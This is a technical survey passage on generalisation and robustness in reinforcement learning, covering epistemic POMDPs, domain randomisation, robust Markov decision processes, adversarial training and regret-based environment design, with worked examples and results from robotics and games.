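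They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and found that it repeated its guesses, as the argument predicts. Two modified versions did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures. Lack of exploration can't explain the result, because they had given DQN a record of every possible guess for every training picture.

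#### Why near-certainty and added randomness are not enough

A policy can be optimal in almost every environment the agent considers possible and still do worse on average than acting at random. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which an action called "switch" earns 1 point per step in environment A and loses c points per step in environment B, while "stay" earns nothing in either. Suppose B has a probability of 1% and c is 200. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, but it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability loses half as much, and always staying loses nothing.

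The best policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in some candidate environment. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and each has its own switching action that earns 1 point there and loses 2 in the other. Without memory, the best policy is to stay, although staying is never optimal once the agent knows which environment it is in. Memory would change this if the agent could observe its rewards, because trying either switching action once would reveal which one was good.

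Making a policy more random helps only if the randomness comes at the right points. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row, the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. The best policy without memory picks its first direction at random and then keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal in half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, its success rate would fall to about 19%. Choosing at random every time would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Algorithms that reward randomness everywhere can therefore do badly, although Ghosh and colleagues also describe a family of goal-reaching problems in which such a reward produces the best policy without memory.

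"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" reports a severe case of overfitting in the Maze game from Procgen. When PPO trained on only 50 levels, its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy it started from. An ensemble method based on the paper's theory avoided this decline.

The argument makes the demanding assumption that the designer's prior is correct. If the prior assigns no probability to a frozen opponent in Pong, the best policy under that prior may still fail against one. The posterior is also very hard to compute for realistic problems. The hidden part does no harm if a single policy is optimal in every candidate environment, the condition Irpan and Song set for a fair benchmark. The argument therefore applies most clearly to hidden changes in dynamics or layout, and less clearly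 to failures when only the colours change.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the epistemic POMDP for agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience. The paper contrasts this approach with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt to a specified distribution of tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning the tasks actually differ, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one true environment that the agent has not fully identified.

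### When similar environments are still hard

Even if a single good policy exists for a whole family of environments, an agent may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how much experience an agent needs to find such a policy. The environments in the study last H steps, share the same states and actions, and give a total reward between 0 and 1.

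An older result, the Simulation Lemma, seems encouraging. Suppose that the reward for any action differs by at most ξ_r between two environments, and that the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ξ_tr. For any policy π, the returns in the two environments then satisfy

$$|R_1(\pi) - R_2(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If two environments have identical dynamics and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's returns over 100 steps differ by at most 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is also good in the other. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because returns can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

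#### Weak Proximity and the hidden path

Malik and colleagues therefore added an assumption. Their *Weak Proximity* condition limits the differences in rewards and dynamics, as in the lemma. It also requires that there be a single policy that, from the usual starting state, comes within α of the best return in every environment of the family.

They proved that this is not enough in the worst case. Finding a policy that comes within 0.25 of the best average return can take a number of trials on the order of

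$$\min\left(|A|^H,\; 2^d\right)$$

where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe each state and action. With two actions, 100 steps and at least 100 features, this is about 10³⁰. The result holds even if α is zero, the dynamics are identical, each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the agent can draw new environments for free and try any action in any state it likes.

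The proof uses a branching tree of paths, divided into many regions. The environments in the family share this tree but differ in where the rewards are. In each environment, every region contains exactly one path with a total reward of 1, so the agent can solve any single environment quickly by searching one region. In nearly all regions, however, the rewarding path changes between environments, so a path found this way yields almost nothing on average. Only one region has a path that gives the full reward in every environment. The agent can't tell from the layout which region that is, and with 100 steps there are about 560 trillion regions. The environments still count as similar because each path's reward comes in small amounts spread over many steps.

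#### What Strong Proximity adds

*Strong Proximity* requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never reach by itself. The hidden-path forest does not meet this condition because the best route from most places changes every year.

Malik and colleagues proved that a simple procedure works if the environments also share deterministic dynamics, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. At each step, the agent samples a set of environments, estimates the best return available after each action in each environment, and takes the action with the highest average estimate. This procedure would fail at the first fork in the hidden-path forest, because every region offers a reward of 1 every year, which makes the averages equal. Under Strong Proximity, the shared policy can do well from wherever the agent ends up, whatever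 it chose earlier.

The number of environments the procedure must sample grows polynomially with H rather than exponentially, but it can still be large. With 20 steps, two actions, a sampling error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 295,000 sampled environments per step. Any shortfall in the shared policy or inaccuracy in the return estimates adds to the error, and its effect grows with H.

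#### What a worst-case theorem means in practice

A worst-case theorem of this kind shows that no algorithm can be efficient on every family that meets the stated conditions, but not how common the hard families are. Malik and colleagues built their hard family so that the agent gets no useful hints about where the lasting path lies, but real tasks often provide them. For example, a walking style that almost works on ice will usually get more reward there than one that fails at once, and an algorithm can improve it gradually.

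The theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on the environments being similar and a shared good policy existing. Such a guarantee needs a further assumption, for example about how the shared policy performs from states off its usual path. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a particular robot will fail. It also doesn't explain the collapse in Breakout, where the policy trained on one version of the game and nobody was searching for a policy that suited a whole family.

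The positive result is also narrow, because few practical problems meet its assumptions. Real robots slip, and their sensors rarely give them the exact state. Malik and colleagues describe the setting as a toy one. They suggest that the exact condition separating tractable from intractable families lies between Weak and Strong Proximity.

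## The view that variation belongs in training: randomised and generated environments

If a policy fails because its training environment never varied, the obvious remedy is to vary the environment. For example, if the opponent is invisible in some training games of Pong, a policy that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball loses those games, and training corrects the policy. More varied training also helped with new backgrounds in *KAGE-Bench* and with the handovers between simulated robots.

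Simulators make the remedy cheap, because changing the friction of a simulated floor only means changing a number.

### The objective and the training loop

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return across randomly drawn environments. Write ξ for an environment's parameters, such as friction and mass, p for the distribution they come from, and M_ξ for the resulting environment. The objective is

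$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[R_{M_\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

This has the same form as the epistemic POMDP, except that the designer chooses the distribution instead of deriving it from evidence. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this average with robust control, which concentrates on the worst case.

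For a walking robot, training might go as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Engineers measure the real robot and adjust the simulator until the two roughly agree.
2. They choose a range for everything they remain unsure of, such as floor friction from 0.4 to 1.2, a load of 0 to 3 kg, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of the rated value.
3. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws one value from each range, say 0.7, 1.8 kg and 96%. The policy does not receive these values.
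4. The policy controls the robot until the episode ends, and the algorithm records what it observed, did and earned.
5. After many episodes with different draws, the algorithm updates the policy to raise its average return.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the average stops rising. The engineers then copy the policy to the real robot without further training.

Some parameters should change more often than once per episode. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend redrawing each parameter as often as it varies in reality. An object's mass stays fixed during an episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly as it warms up. Correlated parameters, such as a material's appearance and its friction, should also vary together.

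To see what the objective adds, suppose a fallen tree in the forest with three routes blocks route A in a share q of training episodes, route B in another share q, and neither in the rest.

| Plan | Average return | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try A, go back and take B if blocked | 10 − 11q | 10 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Try B, go back and take A if blocked | 9 − 9q | 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
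| Take C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When q is 0.1, turning back at a tree earns more than staying there, which is not the case in the nominal forest, so training can teach the policy to turn back. The policy also needs memory, because its choice on returning to the fork has to depend on having found A blocked. Once q passes about 0.36, the best plan is to avoid both risky routes. The same forests are possible at 0.1 and at 0.4, but the best plan differs, so the designer has to get the probabilities right as well as the list of variations.

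### From random textures to random physics

Roboticists had been adding noise to simulated sensors and motors since the 1990s, but the current method dates from about 2017. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They randomised the textures, lighting and camera positions rather than trying to make the images realistic, reasoning that a network trained on enough varied scenes would treat the real one as another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. It was an object detector, not a reinforcement learning policy, although the researchers used it to guide a robot's grasps.

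Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018). They trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target, randomising 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's segments, the puck's friction and the time between actions. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so it could adjust to the puck's behaviour during an episode. The policy worked on the real arm without further training.

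### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

Hand-picked ranges are a weakness of both studies. If the ranges are too narrow, they may not cover real conditions, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) addressed this with *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with no variation and adds more as the policy improves.

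The task was to solve a Rubik's cube with a single humanlike robot hand. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn the cube over in the palm and rotate its faces without dropping it. The policy trained entirely in simulation, where the randomised quantities included the size and mass of the cube, the friction of the fingers, gravity, the slack in the motors and the delay before an action took effect. A separate vision network trained on images with random lighting, colours and camera positions.

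Automatic domain randomisation gives each parameter its own range and adjusts the two ends separately:

1. Every range starts as a single value, the best estimate for the real system.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to an end of its range and draws the others from within theirs.
3. It records how well the policy does in those episodes.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in.

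For example, if the policy handles the largest cube in the current range, the next cubes can be slightly larger. If it keeps dropping them, the range shrinks again. The policy therefore always trains near the limit of its ability, and nobody has to guess in advance how much variation it can tolerate.

Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. *Physical AI* reports that the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations in 6 of 10 trials, and the hardest scrambles, which need 26, in 2 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 26–88% and 3–56%. Individual rotations were more reliable than full solves. If each had the same independent chance of success, a 60% success rate over 15 rotations would mean about 97% per rotation. The result relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the positions of its faces.

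The strongest evidence for the method comes from disturbances that were never part of training. The hand could keep working, though less well, when it wore a rubber glove, when two of its fingers were tied together, or when someone prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. OpenAI presented these as demonstrations and did not measure success rates. In another test, the researchers erased the network's memory partway through a run. The hand slowed down and then recovered its speed over the next few movements, as expected if the network had been using its memory to store facts about the cube and the hand.

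### How many environments are enough

A policy can memorise a small set of random environments just as it can memorise one. Muratore and colleagues analyse the resulting error, which they call the *simulation optimisation bias*. Training finds the policy that scores best on the n environments it happened to draw, and that score is on average at least as high as any policy could achieve across the whole distribution:

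$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{M_{\xi_i}}(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[R_{M_\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose q is 0.1 and training uses one randomly drawn forest. In 90% of cases, A is open and the best score is 10. In the other 10%, A is blocked and the best policy takes B at once for a score of 9. The best training score therefore averages 9.9, although no policy can average more than 8.9 over all forests. Muratore and colleagues show that the expected overestimate never grows as n increases.

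Video games with computer-generated levels let researchers measure how large n has to be. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far end. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The generalisation gap shrank steadily as the sets grew. Overfitting was substantial below about 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Policies trained on a newly generated level in every episode did best.

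The same group then built the 16 Procgen games and found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that policies needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap. The usual 200 levels are therefore far too few to prevent overfitting. Before these studies, most game benchmarks used the same few levels for training and testing, so the problem was easy to miss.

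In many Procgen games, training scores also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is surprising, because a larger set is harder to memorise and the best achievable training score can only fall on average as levels are added. The learning algorithm must therefore have come closer to the best policy when it trained on more levels. This supports adding variation even when only training performance matters, and developers train language-model agents in many environments for similar reasons.

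### When randomised training provably transfers

The cube hand and the game levels show that randomisation can work. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study when it is guaranteed to work. In their model, the designer has M candidate simulators and doesn't know which one matches reality exactly. Training draws a simulator uniformly at random for each episode of H steps and finds the history-dependent policy with the best average return. The *sim-to-real gap* is the best possible return in the real environment minus the return this policy gets there. Unlike the generalisation gap, it compares two policies in one environment.

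The main assumption is that mistakes are reversible, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Without this, the gap can be proportional to H, which is the worst possible scaling. A robot arm that can always return to its starting position meets the condition, but a robot that breaks when it falls does not.

If every two simulators also differ clearly somewhere, by at least δ in the probabilities of what happens after some action, the gap is at most on the order of

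$$\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

where S is the number of states. The important feature is that H appears only inside logarithms. The agent pays once to find out which environment it is in, and after that it acts almost optimally for as long as the episode lasts.

If some simulators are nearly identical, the agent may never find out which one is real. The bound is then on the order of

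$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

The total loss grows with episode length, but the loss per step falls towards zero. Chen and colleagues also prove that this is nearly the best possible, because for some sets of simulators every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) in one of them.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the trained policy with one constructed by hand, so it doesn't depend on how the trained policy behaves. When the simulators differ clearly, the constructed policy goes to the states where they differ, tries the informative actions, eliminates candidates until one is left, and then follows the best policy for that one. Suppose it loses at most C points in any of the M simulators. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. In the worst case, all of that loss falls in the one simulator that matches reality, which makes the gap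 at most M × C. With 100 simulators and a C of 5, the gap could be as large as 500.

Chen and colleagues stress memory as much as randomisation because the hand-built policy has to remember what it has tried. A policy without memory can't work out which environment it is in, so its loss may stay proportional to H.

Real friction varies continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates and training will never draw exactly the right value. The theorem then requires the policy's return to change smoothly near the real value, and the factor M becomes one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If 1% of the draws are close, the bound is about 100 times the hand-built policy's loss. *Physical AI* makes the same point from practice, warning that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no draws fall near it.

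The theorem assumes that one of the simulators is right and that training finds the best policy, which no practical algorithm guarantees. It explains why the method can work without real data, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be on a given robot.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

Engineers often have recordings of the real system and can use them to choose better probabilities. This is *offline* domain randomisation, so called because it needs only existing data and no new trials. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the recordings. Each recorded transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method chooses the mean and spread φ that make the recorded transitions most probable:

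$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

For instance, if a robot's feet slipped often in the recordings, low friction explains the recordings better, so the fitted distribution shifts towards low values. Training then proceeds as before, but with this distribution instead of a uniform one.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the recordings accumulate, provided that the true parameters are among the candidates and no other distribution explains the data equally well. With enough data, the correct simulator therefore has at least half of the probability. In the example with 100 simulators, this reduces the multiplier from 100 to 2, so the worst-case gap falls from 500 to 10.

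The table compares how the bounds grow with M and H. The uniform bound for clearly different simulators is slightly tighter than the original because Fickinger and colleagues improved the proof.

| Candidate simulators | Uniform randomisation | Distribution fitted to enough real data |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Some may be nearly identical | √(M³H log(MH)) | √(MH log(MH)) |

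For a fixed episode length, the first uniform bound grows as M³ log M, where M is the number of candidates, so doubling M makes the bound more than eight times as large. The improvement appears only in the first version of the paper, from June 2025. It follows directly from the argument about average loss, but compares two upper bounds. The actual gap under uniform randomisation may be far below its bound, so the result doesn't show that fitted distributions always transfer better.

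With little data, the fitted distribution can narrow almost to a single wrong value. Fickinger and colleagues extended an existing method, DROPO, with a bonus for keeping the distribution wide, and tested both versions on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. The bonus cut the error in the estimated masses from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. The version with the bonus was less accurate with 40 runs than with 20, which suggests that chance differences between fits are large. They measured only the accuracy of the estimated masses, not whether a policy trained on them worked better.

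### Widening the distribution as far as the policy allows

Without recordings, a designer can let the policy's own performance determine the distribution, as automatic domain randomisation does. A drawback of that method is that it favours the edges of the ranges, which can waste experience. DORAEMON, a method that Tiboni and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead looks for the most varied distribution at which the policy still succeeds often enough:

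$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge 0.5$$

Here 𝓗 is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The designer defines what counts as success. Training starts with a narrow distribution and widens it in steps, as long as the policy succeeds in at least half of its episodes. Choosing a threshold above 50% would give a narrower distribution and more reliable performance within it.

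*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) tested DORAEMON on a simulated high-power laser. The policy adjusts the laser to make its pulses as short and intense as possible. The hidden parameter, B, describes how much the amplifier distorts the pulse. Experts estimate B at about 2 for this laser, but it is hard to measure and changes from day to day. The table gives the average peak intensity as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, and the share of ten test episodes that reached 80% of that maximum at the highest B.

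| Training | B = 1.68 | B = 2.08 | B = 2.87 | Reached 80% at B = 2.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fixed at 2 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 20% |
| Uniform from 1.5 to 2.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 10% |
| Uniform from 1.5 to 2.5, with history | 88.7 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 20% |
| DORAEMON within 1 to 3.5, with history | 86.0 | 85.1 | 79.3 | 40% |

In the last two rows, the policy received its five most recent states, and the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward received B during training. Uniform randomisation raised the scores when these additions were present and lowered them otherwise. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that randomisation needs memory, though the information about B may also have helped.

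The advantage of DORAEMON itself is less clear. It had lower average intensity than uniform randomisation at the two milder settings. It succeeded more often at the hardest one, but only in four episodes against two. Its distribution ended up uniform over the whole permitted range, so the limits Capuano and colleagues set by hand determined the result. They did not test uniform randomisation from 1 to 3.5 with the same algorithm, which would have shown whether widening the range gradually made a difference.

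### Results on physical robots

Randomised training is now standard for walking robots. According to *Physical AI*, policies for legged robots routinely move from simulation to hardware with no further training, provided the simulation also models the motors well. Handling objects is harder because contact, soft materials and camera images all differ from their simulated versions, and successful systems usually add some real data. In a 2025 study the book describes, adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on a real robot arm and a humanoid by an average of 38%. Those policies learned by imitation, so the study is better evidence for simulated variety than for reinforcement learning.

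Robot hands have also improved since the cube. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained policies to use scissors and a screwdriver with two different robot hands. Each policy started from a single recording of a person doing the task. A program translated the person's movements into robot hand movements, and the policy then learned corrections to them through reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers randomised the physics, shifted the tool's starting position by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 30 degrees. All four combinations of hand and tool worked on the real hardware without any training on it.

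As well as using randomisation, Feng and colleagues had to measure the real hands carefully and match the simulator to them, since small errors in friction, compliance or shape add up quickly when a task depends on continuous contact. A motion-capture system tracked the tool's location, so the policy did not have to recognise the tool from camera images.

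## The view that training should target the worst variation

Domain randomisation optimises a policy's average return, so failures in rare conditions have little effect on training. A designer could make such a condition more common, but only after thinking of it. Other researchers use an optimiser to search for the task changes that lower the current policy's return most, then train the policy on those changes.

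### The robust Markov decision process

The idea predates deep learning. Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the theory that has grown up since. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫, which contains every rule that might be the true one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

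$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi, P)$$

This amounts to a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the rule in the set that is worst for that policy. Unlike in domain randomisation, the designer doesn't have to assign probabilities to the rules in the set. If the designer builds the set from recorded data so that it has a 95% chance of containing the true rule, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case return or more.

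In the forest with three routes, suppose that a fallen tree may block A or B, but not both.

| Plan | No tree | A blocked | B blocked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try A, go back and take B if blocked | 10 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Try B, go back and take A if blocked | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The worst-case choice is C, which scores 4 points less than the best plan in the nominal forest. Under domain randomisation, C became the best plan only when a tree blocked each risky route in more than about 36% of episodes, but under the worst-case criterion it is best however rarely trees fall. Choosing at random between A and B doesn't help, because the best such mixture, which starts with A 45% of the time, guarantees an average of only 4.5.

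C is no longer the safest choice if the agent crosses the forest repeatedly and the tree stays where it is. The agent can then try B on the first crossing, keep using it if it is open, and switch to A from then on if it is blocked. Over three crossings, this earns at least 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 points, while C earns 18. If the adversary can move the tree before every crossing, what the agent learned last time doesn't help, and C is again the safest choice.

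Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, distinguish a static model of uncertainty, in which the environment stays fixed during an episode, from a dynamic one, in which it can change at every step. The static model is often the realistic one, since an aircraft's shape does not change from one second to the next. It is also harder to solve in general, because the best policy may need memory.

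### Why the solvable version is too cautious

Most practical algorithms assume that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*. In the simplest version, this means that the adversary can choose the outcome probabilities for each state and action separately, without regard to its choices elsewhere. Write v(s) for the best return that the agent can guarantee from state s. It satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

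where 𝒫 with the subscript s,a contains the possible outcome probabilities for action a in state s. An algorithm can start with a guess for every v(s) and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ at 0.9, 22 passes cut it to about a tenth. This works because the adversary's worst choice in one state never limits its choices in another, which lets the algorithm handle them one at a time.

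The rule that a tree blocks A or B but not both links two places in the forest, so that set is not rectangular. The smallest rectangular set that contains it also includes a forest in which trees block both routes. An agent that tries both and then takes C needs 34 steps, for a return of −14. The agent would choose C anyway, so the extra forest makes no difference here. But suppose C took 25 steps, for a return of −5. With the original set, trying B first guarantees a return of 0. With the rectangular set, the worst case for trying B first falls to −25, so the agent takes C for a return of −5, even though the forest it is avoiding cannot occur.

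Using the exact set would avoid this, but even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Grand-Clément proves this with a map of towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, earns 1 point for each time step spent there, and makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out, so it cannot set each town's probabilities separately. With n towns, the adversary cannot push the return below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it can reach that value only if some tour visits every town exactly once before returning home. Finding the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

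The rectangularity assumption becomes less accurate as the number of uncertain quantities grows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the exact set to a ball and the rectangular set to the box around it. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Nearly all of the ten-dimensional box lies towards its corners, where many quantities are far from their nominal values at once. The paper also notes that the hardness proofs do not cover ball-shaped sets, and it gives the first algorithms for finding the worst case in them.

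Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, found a different compromise for problems in which the uncertainty comes from a few shared causes. The transition probabilities in every state are fixed mixtures of a small number of factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. For example, if one factor represents wet ground, worsening it affects every state in which the ground matters. The best policy is still efficient to compute. In two numerical examples, it earned more reward than a policy computed for a rectangular set, both at the nominal values and in empirical tests.

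### A second network as the adversary

Simulated robots have too many states for these exact calculations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses a second neural network as the adversary. The researchers thought it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and use, but argued that such differences often act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground.

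The *protagonist* controls the robot, while the adversary applies forces to chosen points on its body. For the one-legged Hopper, the adversary pushes on the foot. Whatever reward the protagonist receives in a time step, the adversary receives its negative. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the protagonist for some number of updates.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed and train the adversary.
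3. Repeat until neither improves much.

A fixed adversary would not be enough, because the protagonist could learn to counter only that adversary's pushes. The designer still sets the maximum force. If it is zero, the method is the same as ordinary training, and if it is high enough, the adversary can prevent any progress.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. The adversary learned sensible tactics, such as pushing Hopper sideways in mid-air and reducing its grip on landing. Even with no disturbance at test time, the best policy for Walker2d scored 5,854 after adversarial training and 5,418 after ordinary training. For HalfCheetah, the scores were 5,444 and 5,093. The best scores for Hopper and a simulated swimmer were about 1% lower after adversarial training.

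The researchers then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, neither of which had varied in training. For most combinations, the adversarially trained policies earned considerably more reward. This is stronger evidence than their success against newly trained adversaries, because those attacked in much the same way as the adversaries used in training. It supports the claim that forces can stand in for changes in dynamics that nobody listed in advance. However, pushing a robot's foot cannot simulate a repainted ball or a relabelled button. Kumar and colleagues later compared SMERL with this method, among others.

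An adversary can also alter what the policy observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks of both types. The simplest attack on observations calculates the direction in which a small change to the network's input would do the most damage, then moves the input a single step that way. It needs access to the network's weights, which a designer has during training.

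### Choosing environments by regret

An adversary that can redesign the whole environment to minimize the agent's reward can make the task impossible. In a maze, for example, it can wall off the goal. The agent learns nothing from such a maze because every policy fails in it.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues addressed this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) by giving the adversary a different objective, called *regret*. The regret of a policy π in an environment M is the best possible return there minus the return of π:

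$$\text{regret}(\pi, M) = \max_{\pi'} R_M(\pi') - R_M(\pi)$$

High regret means that the agent did badly in a maze where it could have done well. Regret is zero in a maze with no way to the goal, because no agent could have done better, and in an easy maze that the agent has mastered.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. One network draws a maze and two agents try to solve it. The estimated regret is the second agent's return minus the first's, and both the maze-drawing network and the second agent receive it as their reward. They therefore earn the most reward from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. As the first agent improves, the mazes have to become harder. Agents trained this way solved some complex, unfamiliar mazes on which agents trained with random mazes, or with mazes designed only to minimise their return,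 mostly failed.

Minimizing worst-case regret also leads to a less cautious policy in the forest. Trying A first has a regret of 10 if A is blocked, because it earns −1 when going straight to B would have earned 9. Trying B first has a regret of 10 if B is blocked. Always taking C has a regret of at most 4, but a policy that tries A first once in every 11 crossings and otherwise takes C does slightly better, with an expected regret of about 3.6 in its worst version.

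No policy can reach zero regret here, because the tree is hidden and regret is measured against a policy made for that particular forest. An environment may therefore have high regret even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it. This is less of a problem when one policy can be optimal in every version, as in the mouse-and-cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, so a regret-based search tends to keep selecting such mazes even if they are rare. In their experiments, policies trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than those trained on random mazes, although the searches did not always find the high-regret mazes.

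Later methods dropped the maze-drawing network, which is difficult to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which starts with simple levels and makes small random edits, such as adding a wall. It keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret and edits them again. Its agents succeeded in about half of their attempts at mazes much larger than any they had trained on.

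A recent successor is PATH, from Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. ACCEL edits a level as soon as the agent has trained on it, whether or not the agent has learned to solve it. PATH moves on to a harder version only once the agent's average reward passes a threshold. It first follows many random paths from easy levels to hard ones to cover the range of environments quickly, then concentrates on paths through levels with high estimated regret. It estimates regret from how far the agent's rewards exceeded the agent's own predictions, so it does not need a second agent. On grid mazes and a two-legged walking task, PATH generalised substantially better than earlier methods, including ACCEL. However, the designer has to define what makes one environment a harder version of another, so a person again makes part of the choice of variations.

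In games, a search can also choose the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which selects pairs of opponents and environments with high regret in laser tag and car racing games. Choosing the opponent and environment separately can miss the most useful pair, because an opponent that is only moderately strong on average may be the hardest to beat on a particular track.

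### Keeping the adversary in check

Training two networks against each other is less stable than training one, because each network's updates change the problem the other has to solve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, cite earlier work showing that the method of Pinto and colleagues can fail to converge even in simple linear problems. They also show that an overly strong adversary keeps knocking down a simulated walking robot. Much of the training data then comes from a robot that is close to the ground and barely moving, so the policy gets little practice at walking.

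Their remedy is to penalise the adversary whenever the robot is already in danger, for example when its torso is too low. The adversary then does better by disturbing a robot that is walking steadily. Strengthening attacks on a robot in danger instead made training much less stable. The full method, RACER, also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate future reward. The table gives each finished policy's average return against a new adversary trained to defeat it, with standard deviations over five training runs.

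| Task | Method of Pinto and colleagues | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 310 ± 27 |
| Pole-balancing | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

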